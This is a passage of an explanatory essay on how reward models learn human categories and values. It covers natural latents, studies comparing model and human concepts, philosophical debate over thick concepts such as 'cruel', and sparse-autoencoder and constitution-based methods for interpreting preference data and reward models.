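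A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. The researchers also found a large gap between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team had used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its other tendencies, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 ordinary comparisons would fail to close the gap.

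These experiments were limited in scope. Nearly all the answers were one word long, although searches for short token sequences in the 2025 study gave similar results. The controlled training used small models from three families, all released in 2024. Agency and communion are only two of the many dimensions on which language models might differ, and removing several differences at once could require more data.

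The study's larger limit here is that it is about values rather than categories. Psychologists drew up the word lists, so the results don't show that a Llama or Gemma model groups the words in that way. Two models could divide words into identical categories and still rank the categories differently. The study does show that a developer can't count on taking only categories from pretraining and getting all the values from people, because the pretrained model already has some values, which training on comparisons has to overcome.

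### Why different learners might form the same categories

Pretraining can supply categories that suit people only if a model trained to predict text ends up with distinctions like theirs. According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, it often will, because a wide range of minds in the same environment should settle on roughly the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out mathematical conditions that guarantee a concept in one mind has a counterpart in another.

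They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, and the two variables may be quite different. Alice's variable, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ)P(X₂ | Λ).
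- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in two distant corners of a container, and once the temperature is known, the movements of molecules in one corner reveal almost nothing more about those in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent. Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, so it must include everything the two parts have in common. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it can be read from either part, so it is something they have in common and Bob's variable determines it. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice's is guaranteed to be a function of his only if each part determines it separately.

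The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with the same coin. If every bias was equally likely at first, the two majorities nearly always agree, and the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias can then work out the majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

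A language model has to predict the second half of an answer from the first, so the theory can be applied to the two halves of answer A about the painkiller. The answer's politeness probably shows in both halves, which makes it redundant, but the same is true of its language, subject and reading level. A variable that satisfies mediation has to include all of these, so the natural latent here is a bundle that contains politeness along with much else. The correct daily limit appears in a single sentence, so it isn't redundant within the answer, though it is redundant across the many web pages that state it. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect a language model to encode both properties, but less reason to expect it to use a separate number for either.

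The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to agree already on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, so the theorem derives shared categories from shared units. They must also make the same predictions, and a natural latent must exist, which isn't always the case. The theorem doesn't establish that real learners find natural latents when they do exist. Wentworth and Lorell expect them to, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that carries everything one part reveals about another, and a system with limited capacity has a reason to prefer small variables.

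Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. Five yes-or-no examples can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 possible meanings, so a baby who learns a word from five must already have ruled out nearly all the others. This strongly supports the weak requirement in the case of babies.

### How closely models' categories match human ones

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested more than 40 language models on data from classic psychology experiments. People in those experiments had judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as whether a chair is a good example of furniture. The researchers used a program to sort each model's representations of the items into clusters, then compared the clusters with the human categories. They scored agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

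Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for a model's input representation and about 0.55 for its best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. So pretraining recovers a good deal of the way people divide up everyday objects, even in fairly small models. However, the program was given the number of clusters, and choosing each model's best layer raises the score a little.

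The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a bat, and the researchers checked whether more typical items were closer to their category in the representation. For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. The researchers measured this in the input representation, before a model has processed any context, so a reward model that reads a later layer might do better. If it doesn't, it could separate polite answers from rude ones and still misjudge which of two polite answers is more courteous.

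Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress meaning more aggressively than people. Their measure is the sum of the bits needed to identify an item and the spread of items within each cluster, and the models' clusters score better on it than human categories. That isn't very surprising, because the clustering program minimises the same spread, while people formed categories such as "furniture" for other purposes.

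Other researchers ask people which of three objects is the odd one out, because the third object changes what the other two have in common. As *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains, a tomato and milk might go together as food when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. The resulting collection now holds 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

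In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million such judgements from models, including some trained on images as well as text, and extracted 66 dimensions that explain the models' choices. Xinhua (2025), the Chinese news agency, reports that the dimensions correlate strongly with activity in the human brain regions that respond to particular categories, and that models trained on images matched people's choices better.

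An earlier study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), found less stability. It tested GPT-3 in three ways and compared the resulting similarities between concepts with those from the same three tests on people. The table shows how much of the variance in the human results each test of GPT-3 explained.

| Test given to GPT-3 | Human feature lists | Human odd-one-out choices | Human similarity ratings |
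|---|---|---|---|
| Checking lists of features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Odd one out | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Rating pairs for similarity | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's categories look remarkably human in the top row but hardly human in the bottom row. Later models may be more consistent than GPT-3, which dates from 2020, but citing one test as proof that a model has or lacks a category still calls for caution. *Asking without Telling* (2020) used a method for drawing categories out of two older models and found that BERT's representation picked out dates and ELMo's picked out people, but it likewise warns that the method can miss categories that are there.

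How a task is presented can also change which property a model uses. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) tested models on sets of objects in which one had a unique shape and another a unique colour, asking for the odd one out. The models almost always chose one of these two, but how often they chose each depended on whether the objects appeared in pictures or in text. With only three objects, the models chose shape more often, and the difference between pictures and text reversed. The paper found no obvious reason for this.

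Some human categories depend on experience that text doesn't supply. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of language models. The models matched people well on properties such as emotion, but not on those tied to the senses or movement. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-4 came closer to people's ratings than GPT-3.5 did, and linked the improvement to GPT-4's training on images. On this evidence, a reward model trained only on text should judge whether a reply is comforting more reliably than whether a robot's grip looks too tight.

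### Whether pretraining meets either requirement

Pretraining meets the weak requirement. The Llama and Gemma reward models learned from identical comparisons with identical settings but ranked the same words differently, so the difference must come from their inductive biases. Such biases can suit a task poorly, as those of the unadjusted vision models did for the robot arm.

Whether pretraining also meets the strong requirement depends first on what counts as explicit. If a distinction is explicit whenever a weighted sum of a pretrained model's internal numbers can recover it, the model has many explicit categories before it receives any feedback. Under the strong requirement, the categories must also be fixed, but training on comparisons normally changes the representation along with the weights. Tian and colleagues' robots learned well because people's preferences changed what counted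 as similar.

A defender could drop "fixed" and claim only that some categories must be there at the start. Reward models built on language models fit that claim, but they aren't evidence that it holds for every learner, since all of them were pretrained. Tien and colleagues' networks had no pretraining, and they still learned a roughly correct reward for the running robot, though the researchers had given them forward speed as an input.

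## Whether a category can be separated from its evaluation

A designer can measure how fast the running robot moves before asking anyone whether speed is good, because the speed is the same whether or not people approve of it. But working out which acts are cruel may already involve judging them, in which case nobody can sort acts into cruel and not cruel first and collect evaluations afterwards. The most radical opponents of the strong requirement believe many of the categories people care about are like cruelty in this respect.

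### Thin and thick concepts

Philosophers call "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" thin concepts, because they evaluate something while describing it very little. "Cruel", "selfish" and "courageous" are thick concepts, which evaluate and describe at once. Calling an act selfish is normally a criticism, but a bad act is selfish only if the person put themselves ahead of others to some degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, the name comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote in 1985 that such concepts are guided by the world and guide action.

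On the simplest account, a thick concept is a description with an attitude attached. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, discusses an example by Allan Gibbard. An imaginary people, the Kumi, use the word "gopa" for killing an outsider in the face of danger, and they glory in such acts. A visitor who found these killings horrifying could still learn exactly when the Kumi would use the word. A learning system could likewise learn the description first, then get the attitude from feedback. If every thick concept worked like "gopa", the description could be a feature and the attitude its weight.

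### McDowell's outsider

In 1981, John McDowell argued that evaluative concepts don't all work this way. His target was non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements mainly express attitudes instead of stating facts. Later philosophers have mostly applied the argument to thick concepts. For "cruel", it runs as follows:

1. If "cruel" is a description plus an attitude, the description alone determines which acts are cruel.
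2. An outsider could then learn where the word applies, even in new cases, without trying to understand why people disapprove of cruelty.
3. No outsider could do that.
4. So "cruel" is not a description plus an attitude.

McDowell's outsider neither shares a community's values nor tries to see the point of them. Williams thought that an anthropologist who did try could learn to anticipate how people use a thick word without sharing their values, but only by grasping the word's evaluative point in imagination.

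Someone might believe that the outsider fails because it is hard to describe cruelty without evaluating it. Margaret Little, another philosopher, suggested that people can be cruel by kicking a dog, by making fun of someone sensitive or by forgetting a party invitation, while the pain of a spinal tap (a needle into the lower back to draw off fluid) is not cruel. The description "causes suffering" wrongly includes the spinal tap, and "causes suffering on purpose" leaves out the forgotten invitation. "Causes needless suffering" does better, but calling suffering needless is already an evaluation. A jockey may need to whip a horse to win a race, so anyone who calls the horse's suffering needless has decided that winning isn't worth it.

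Croom makes the same argument about courage. Someone who slaps crying babies in a hospital so that he can read in peace shows strength and determination in the face of conflict, but no courage. A definition could also require an appropriate amount of good sense, but deciding what is appropriate would again involve an evaluation.

Failed definitions are only weak evidence, though. They show that cruelty is hard to describe, but the outsider might still learn to recognise it in a way that nobody can put into words.

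### What it means for a concept to be shapeless

McDowell's explanation for the outsider's failure is that there may be no such description to find. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) defines the shape of a concept as whatever unites everything that falls under it. "Cruel" is non-evaluatively shapeless if cruel acts share no non-evaluative feature that sets them apart from other acts.

A shapeless concept can still depend entirely on non-evaluative facts. Most philosophers accept that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way, such as the pain caused or the reason for causing it. Suppose someone lists a million acts in complete non-evaluative detail and marks the cruel ones. Identical entries will always have the same mark. But the list may contain no non-evaluative pattern that a reader could use to mark the next act. The reader would then be like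 the learner that remembered 999 out of 1,000 judgements and could not predict the last.

In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen separates two claims called "shapelessness". The weaker is that no non-evaluative description is part of the meaning of "cruel". The stronger is that no non-evaluative similarity unites cruel acts, not even one that research might discover, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Only the stronger claim would be a problem for machine learning, because a program can use a pattern that isn't part of any word's meaning. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the stronger claim in the literature. Philosophers have instead offered it as the best explanation of why attempts to describe cruelty in non-evaluative terms keep failing.

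### What the argument assumes about its opponents

Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects to McDowell's assumption that non-cognitivists believe both that people can apply words like "cruel" correctly or incorrectly and that doing so requires the word to pick out a natural kind. Few of them believe both. A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson denied that moral words express genuine judgements. Gibbard and Simon Blackburn think that moral words do express them, but that people can use a word consistently without its picking out a natural kind.

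On Blackburn's view, people who call kicking a dog cruel but don't call a spinal tap cruel only have to be able to point to a relevant difference between the two, such as the doctor's purpose. They don't have to find a feature that all cruel acts share. Blackburn can therefore remain a non-cognitivist while accepting that an outsider might never master some evaluative words.

These replies defend non-cognitivism, but they don't show that categories can be separated from evaluations. Someone who accepts Blackburn's account of consistency can still agree with McDowell that the outsider fails.

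Blomberg considers another reply, that perhaps some evaluative words are shapeless but none of the important ones are. Blackburn's examples of shapeless words are "funny", "gross" and "divine", and he thinks that "cruel" and "courageous" do have a descriptive shape. One reason to expect important words to have a shape is that this makes them easier to teach. Children do seem to generalise from a few examples of cruelty, such as pulling a cat's tail or mocking a classmate, to cases that nobody has shown them. But they may do this by noticing what adults find shocking in each case, so the ease of teaching doesn't show which kind of similarity they use.

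Blomberg also points out that the claim about the outsider rests on intuition, and that R. M. Hare, a leading non-cognitivist, had the opposite intuition. Hare imagined a hard-bitten person who doesn't value kindness but can easily predict whom others will call kind. Blomberg thinks the burden of proof is on Hare, who has to show that every thick concept has a descriptive equivalent, whereas McDowell needs only one that doesn't. Even so, Blomberg concludes that McDowell's argument is remarkably weak for one that philosophers cite so often.

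### Horses, pain and context

Väyrynen mainly objects that people can't define most ordinary words either. Nobody has produced a satisfactory definition of "horse" or "red" that avoids the word itself. "Painful" isn't an evaluative word on his view, yet it seems impossible to say what all painful things have in common without using the idea of pain. If we can't say what unites cruel acts except that they are cruel, "cruel" may just be another word of this kind, and the difficulty would be no evidence that evaluation is part of the category.

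A program can learn to recognise horses from labelled photographs without a definition of "horse". It might likewise learn to recognise cruelty from examples, even though attempts to define cruelty in other terms have failed. That failure suggests, however, that an engineer would struggle to write "cruel" into a list of features by hand.

Väyrynen adds that many evaluative words have a shape once the context is fixed. Suppose that, in some context, an act is selfish if someone chooses happiness for themselves when they could have given others over ten units more. Taking 5 units when others could have had 20 is then selfish, because the difference is 15, but taking 5 when others could have had 13 is not. An outsider could apply this rule without minding selfishness. The threshold changes between contexts, and people may disagree about where it should be, but the same is true of "old", which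 applies to bees and redwood trees at very different ages.

"Cruel" is harder to treat in this way because it seems to depend on several things, including how much pain there is, what the pain is for and what the person felt while causing it. The context might determine how much each of these counts. For example, people who argue about whether boiling a lobster alive is cruel may disagree about how much a lobster suffers, or about how much suffering a better meal can excuse. An outsider could investigate how much the lobster suffers, but would have to find out what the insiders value to learn how much they think the meal excuses.

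### Compounds in which the evaluation helps draw the boundary

McDowell's argument works only against accounts in which the description does all the sorting. Roberts shows that other compounds escape it. Consider this one:

An act is cruel if it causes suffering and is bad because it causes suffering.

Suppose "cruel" means causing suffering and being bad for that reason. A spinal tap causes suffering but isn't bad for that reason, so it isn't cruel. The description and the evaluation are separate parts of this definition, yet nobody could apply it without making the evaluation, so an outsider who doesn't make it would fail, as McDowell said. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* likewise concludes that McDowell's argument threatens only views on which some description covers exactly the same cases as the thick concept.

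Roberts adds the condition that there must be no manageable set of rules for when suffering makes an act bad. If such rules existed, someone could add them to the description, and the outsider could learn the longer description instead.

In another compound she considers, "cruel" means only that an act is bad and has certain unnamed properties, all to do with causing suffering, that make anything that has them bad. A complete description exists, but it isn't part of the meaning of "cruel". An outsider could discover it in principle, though probably not in practice. If "cruel" works like this, a program with enough examples might find the description where a human outsider would give up.

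Defining "cruel" as a compound, such as "causes suffering and is bad because of it", also has difficulties. What a driver does when he glances at his phone and breaks a cyclist's leg fits this definition, but we would call him careless, not cruel. A defender of compounds could add a requirement of indifference to the victim, but someone can forget to invite a person because of a bad memory, without being indifferent. Cruelty also may not require suffering, since mocking a patient in a coma seems cruel even if the patient hears nothing.

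Some philosophers conclude that thick concepts are irreducibly thick, meaning that no analysis can split them into a description and a thin evaluation. According to Roberts, they must hold that such a concept is non-evaluatively shapeless, and also that its instances need not share even one particular non-evaluative property. They must also hold that calling an act cruel is an evaluation in its own right, not a way of calling it bad. Her example is tact. Leaving a conversation quietly can be tactful, but so can interrupting someone who is about to embarrass himself. On this view, people have to judge each case individually, because there is no useful general principle for identifying which features make an act tactful.

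The examples of the careless driver and the patient in a coma fit this view well, but they don't establish it, because they count only against particular definitions. Roberts herself says that nothing in McDowell's remarks proves that evaluative concepts are shapeless. She aims to clarify what the view involves.

### Predicting a word and having the concept

Hare's hard-bitten person shows that one can predict how people will use an evaluative word without sharing their values. In ordinary life, someone who rejects traditional sexual morality, and so never calls anything lewd, may still know what a strict grandmother would call lewd, because he can imagine how she would react.

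But McDowell never denied that this was possible. The man uses what he knows about his grandmother's attitudes, whereas McDowell's outsider isn't allowed to make sense of the attitudes at all. If modelling other people's evaluations is the only way to find the boundary of "lewd", that supports McDowell's claim. Blomberg complains that nobody has clearly explained how grasping an evaluative point in imagination differs from accepting it. The difference is at least easy to illustrate with a learning system, which could classify acts by predicting how disgusted people will be, even if its own behaviour is trained towards something else.

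A pretrained language model is therefore a poor test of McDowell's argument. It has learned from text in which people accuse one another of cruelty, make excuses and argue about whether the excuses are good enough. If it accurately labels new acts as cruel, it may do so by having picked up those people's evaluative outlook. A fairer test would use a learner that gets only non-evaluative records of what happened, each marked "cruel" or "not cruel". If that learner matched people's verdicts on new and unusual cases, it would be much harder to believe that the outsider must fail.

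Such a success would still not prove that cruelty has a simple descriptive shape. Blomberg cites Jonathan Dancy's argument that artificial neural networks show how a natural creature could master a shapeless concept. On this argument, a network can learn to recognise a new case by its resemblance to many past cases, even if no single feature is common to them all.

A program can also match people's verdicts without having the concept. Suppose everyone in a fishing village believes that fish feel nothing, so nobody calls it cruel to leave them gasping on the deck. A program that predicts the villagers' words will correctly predict "not cruel". If the villagers then learn that fish do feel pain, those who understand cruelty can see that they were wrong all along. The program can predict their new verdicts only if it has learned how they would respond to the news, and not just which acts they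 used to condemn. Väyrynen notes that the debate often fails to distinguish the acts that competent speakers call cruel from those that really are cruel. This is a practical problem for anyone who trains a system on people's judgements, because the training rewards agreement even with mistaken judgements.

### What preferences leave out

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a thin concept, because it ranks one option above another without including the reason. Utility functions, which put a number on how strongly someone prefers each option, are equally thin. They think a system that learns only preferences from feedback is unlikely to extend them to new options in ways people would endorse, because people construct their preferences from reasons, which usually involve thick concepts such as honesty, health or beauty.

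For example, if a system has learned that someone rejected a farm plan because it was cruel to the hens, it can apply the same reason to a plan for keeping pigs.

One remedy would be to treat each thick concept as a feature in a reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favour of this but think it oversimplifies. Judging whether an act is helpful requires estimating what the other person was trying to do and whether the act brought them closer to doing it. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with the rest of its field. They also doubt that a reward function can always add up such judgements, because people sometimes can't say whether one option is better overall. Their example is a choice between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom.

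Their objection to features is different from McDowell's. They say that applying thick concepts takes complicated reasoning, but they don't claim that an outsider couldn't do it. In fact, someone who didn't care whether anyone got help could follow their account of helpfulness. In their proposed model of human decisions, separate procedures first evaluate the options under each concept, another weighs the results against each other where it can, and a last one chooses. Since choices alone may reveal too little about the concepts, they suggest that language models could supply an approximate understanding of them, built into a more structured model of how people think.

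Most alignment research still uses preferences to represent values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that 82% of the papers it surveyed do this, while 3% use "thick" descriptions. The 3% figure overstates the attention to thick concepts, because the survey uses "thick" in the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's sense, for descriptions rich in cultural context, which needn't evaluate anything. *Accounting for Context* (2026) similarly objects that researchers often reduce a moral theory to a ranking of outcomes, which loses the theory's account of why one outcome is better than another.

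There is a little evidence on whether language models handle description and evaluation separately. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that pass information between words, in 14 models. The heads that the researchers had linked to moral judgement carried only about a fifth more of the effect on pairs of texts that called for such a judgement than on pairs that only described a person. This suggests that description and evaluation share much of their machinery. However, other language models, which were more lenient than the human annotators, had checked the labels on the 58 descriptive pairs. Two calculations can also share machinery and still be separable.

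### Which requirement the argument threatens

If McDowell is right about "cruel", the strong requirement fails for cruelty unless the learner gets people's evaluations before the feedback starts. Non-evaluative categories such as "causes pain" and "done on purpose" would not be enough to pick out the cruel acts, so the category could not be complete before anyone had evaluated anything. A defender could limit the requirement to categories like "grasps the ball", which the argument does not affect, but the requirement would then no longer cover many of the categories that matter most in judging people and their answers.

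Someone who thinks categories must come before feedback can answer McDowell's argument by appealing to pretraining. A language model is trained on text containing many evaluations before any rater compares two of its answers, so it may have the category "cruel" before the feedback, though not before all evaluation. Learning both the category's boundary and the attitude from text before receiving feedback is compatible with McDowell's argument, which rules out learning the whole boundary first from neutral description and adding the attitude later.

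The weak requirement holds in any case, and shapelessness would make it harder to meet. A spinal tap looks much more like a stabbing than like a forgotten party invitation. A learner that judged similarity only by movements and objects would group the spinal tap with the stabbing, and would need many corrections before it grouped the stabbing and the forgotten invitation together as wrongs.

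## Checking whether learned categories match human ones

A learner that groups spinal taps with stabbings will still match people's judgments about most acts, because spinal taps are rare. To find the mistake, a developer has to decide what kind of agreement to test and find out what the learner's categories are.

### Four kinds of match

Suppose a reward model has an internal category that its developers call "honest". It could match the category people use in four ways.

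| Kind of match | What has to agree | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Same cases | The model and people put the same answers in the category | Have people label a sample of answers, and compare |
| Same value | The model and people think equally well or badly of answers in the category | Compare the model's weight on the category with people's choices |
| Same extension | The model and people still agree in situations unlike the training data | Change one property at a time, or collect cases where properties that usually go together come apart |
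| Predictability | People can foresee which answers the model will put in the category | Tell people what the category is and ask them to predict how the model will sort new answers |

A model can match people in some ways but not others. It might identify honest answers perfectly but give them low scores, or agree with people about ordinary answers but disagree about white lies. If a model counts an answer as honest whenever it contains the word "honestly", people who know the rule can easily predict how it will classify an answer, but it picks out the wrong answers.

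A reward model doesn't come with a list of its categories, so researchers look for them in the preference data or inside the model. Many use the same tool for both.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that describes a representation as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. It works in four steps:

1. It compares the representation, x, with each of M patterns and gives each pattern a strength.
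2. It keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.
3. It multiplies each remaining strength by the numbers that make up its pattern, and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x.
4. Training adjusts the patterns to make the error, ‖x − x̂‖², as small as possible across many texts.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the products gives strengths of 3, 4 and 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. If K is 1, the autoencoder keeps only the 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4) exactly.

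Each strength is a feature in the autoencoder's output. M can be larger than the number of entries in x, while K is always small. The idea, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, is that a large collection of texts involves many concepts but a single sentence involves only a few.

The features are unnamed at first. A language model names each one by reading texts in which the feature is strong and texts in which it is weak, and describing what the strong examples have in common. A language model then applies the description to other texts, and the researchers check whether its answers match the feature's actual strengths. This tests predictability, using a language model in place of people.

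Peng and colleagues contrast autoencoders with concept bottleneck models, whose designers choose the concepts before training. These models therefore have the explicit list needed to meet the strong requirement. An autoencoder finds its features without such a list, but in a representation that pretraining has already shaped.

Autoencoders are more useful for finding categories that nobody thought to test than for checking a category the developer already has in mind. One evaluation that Peng and colleagues review used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier that used an autoencoder's features did no better than one that used the original representation. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model represents honesty can therefore train a simple classifier on the original representation.

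### Finding categories in preference data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders in a three-step method to study seven collections of preferences, including one from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and one from Reddit.

A program turns both answers in a pair into lists of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. The autoencoder learns from these differences, so each feature describes a way two answers can differ. The autoencoder has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair.

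Second, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference between the answers. Another model then reads 300 other pairs and decides which answer has more of the property described. The researchers keep the description if the correlation between these decisions and the feature's strengths is statistically significant.

Third, they estimate how each feature, z, relates to people's choices, while allowing for the difference in length, ℓ:

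P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

A positive β means people tend to choose the answer with more of the property. α accounts for any general tendency to pick the first answer, and γ accounts for the effect of length.

The first two steps show which preferences a dataset could reveal, without using people's choices. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, no number of choices will show whether people value politeness. The third step estimates how much people value each property.

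People in different datasets put opposite values on the same property. On LMArena, a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, another preference dataset, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. Jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and lowered it in HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on one group's preferences could therefore recognise refusals or jokes as well as people do and still value them wrongly for the other group.

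Individuals within a dataset disagree too. Annotators for the Community Alignment dataset strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A test of whether a model values lists as humans do therefore has to specify which humans the model is being compared with.

### How well the descriptions fit

The features predict people's choices fairly well. The researchers measured this with AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The 32 features averaged 0.672, and a reward model with access to the full text averaged 0.766. By the researchers' calculation, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

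The researchers also had 5,000 written explanations from annotators, which the method never used. A language model judged that 60.4% of them matched at least one of the four features active in the pair. But it also judged that 33.3% matched at least one of four features chosen at random from the inactive ones, so many of the matches must come from vague explanations or a lenient judge. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 features and rated all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

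The test of the descriptions themselves is easy to pass. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is statistically significant, so a description could pass while accounting for only about 3% of the variation in the feature's strength. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading examples with a range of strengths.

The method would probably also miss the most important difference between the two painkiller answers, which is that one dose is dangerous. Its features could describe the courteous opening and the source, but the lists of numbers the researchers used are unlikely to encode correctness. This is partly why they removed questions with objectively correct answers.

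Even a good description shows only that a property correlates with people's choices. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves on the political left or in the centre. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those questions. The annotators were probably objecting to irrelevance, but a reward model could learn to give lower scores to answers that emphasise sustainability even when it is relevant.

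### Asking a language model for the principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, use language models to write the list of categories directly. In constitutional AI, a model gives feedback according to a written list of principles, or constitution. The inverse problem is to start with the feedback and find a short constitution that would reproduce it:

choose c to maximise agreement(people's choices, a language model's choices under c), with at most n principles in c

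A language model first reads each pair of answers and the person's choice between them, then proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. For every pair, a language model then decides whether each remaining principle favours the first answer, favours the second or isn't relevant.

Finally, the program discards principles that don't help, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top n. This ranking favours common properties over reliable ones. A principle that is right on 60 pairs and wrong on 40 scores 20, while one that applies to 15 pairs and is right every time scores 15. By default, the program also discards any principle relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. If the pairs came from a general collection of questions, it would drop a rule about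 safe doses, however strongly people felt about it.

The researchers tested the method on 30 made-up pairs that followed three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions often closely resembled the true rules, and a model that used them reproduced the choices better than one that picked the "best" answer.

Human choices were a harder test. On AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without a constitution as with one, so the agreement couldn't show whether the principles had any effect. The researchers therefore reversed every choice. GPT-4o then agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without a constitution, and 66% of the time with one it had derived from 65 reversed pairs. When it derived the constitution from 324 pairs and was tested on the other 324, the figures were 34% and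 61%.

Reversing the choices changes the value placed on each category but not the categories themselves, since a polite answer is still polite when people mark it down. The result shows that GPT-4o can use a few written principles to assign values to categories it already has. GPT-3.5-Turbo, using the same constitutions, did no better than chance on the reversed choices.

Findeis and colleagues say that a constitution loses information and that other constitutions could explain the same data. A constitution that reproduces people's choices is therefore only one possible account of their categories. Movva and colleagues report that Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference against refusals on LMArena, and that their own method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

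### Looking inside the reward model

Both methods describe the data, but a reward model trained on it might have used something else. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduce SARM, a reward model with an autoencoder built into it, so its score has to be computed from the autoencoder's features.

They first trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using about a billion tokens of ordinary web text. It has 16 features for every number in the representation. For the larger Llama model, with 4,096 numbers, that makes 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once. The researchers then removed the layers above the autoencoder and computed the score as a weighted sum of the features:

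r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

They learned the weights from about 80,000 comparisons. During this stage they kept the autoencoder fixed but continued to train the layers below it. A feature's definition therefore stays the same, but the representation it is computed from changes, so different texts may activate it.

SARM is easier to check than an ordinary reward model in one respect, because anyone can read the numerical weight on each feature. Feature 58353, "Calculations and programming", has a weight of +0.000801, so at a strength of 10 it adds about 0.008 points to the score. The researchers class both this feature and another, "Ethical considerations", as positive.

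It is harder to tell whether the names are right. The researchers say there are too many features to interpret by hand, so GPT-4o wrote the descriptions after reading texts that activated each feature. The three example texts shown for feature 58353 are the end of a chemistry calculation, a remark about reusable code, and the end of a mathematical argument. The name fits all three, but the chemistry and mathematics texts both end with a boxed answer, so the feature could be partly a response to boxed answers. Even if the name is right, a positive weight on this feature rewards an answer for containing calculations, whether or not they are correct.

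The researchers also changed the weights on a group of safety features. Scores changed substantially on the target dataset and very little on the original one. The formula guarantees part of this result, since changing the weight of an inactive feature has no effect. But it doesn't guarantee that the answers whose scores changed would mostly be the intended ones, as they were, which suggests that the features were active on roughly the right cases.

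*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores each feature by how much more often it is active in good (chosen) answers than in bad (rejected) ones. A feature active in 30% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected ones scores 0.2. The method takes the 128 features with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest, then trains a small network on those 256 features. The network has less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the methods it was compared with. Of the reward models tested, it had the highest accuracy on truthfulness and beat most of the others on two safety datasets.

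Liu and colleagues call these features interpretable, but SparseRM doesn't use their names or descriptions when it computes a score, so its accuracy is no evidence that the features match categories people would recognise. Choosing features by frequency also can't distinguish a property from others that usually occur with it. If honest answers in the data are nearly always polite, a politeness feature will have almost the same difference in frequency as an honesty feature.

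### Letting people edit the inferences

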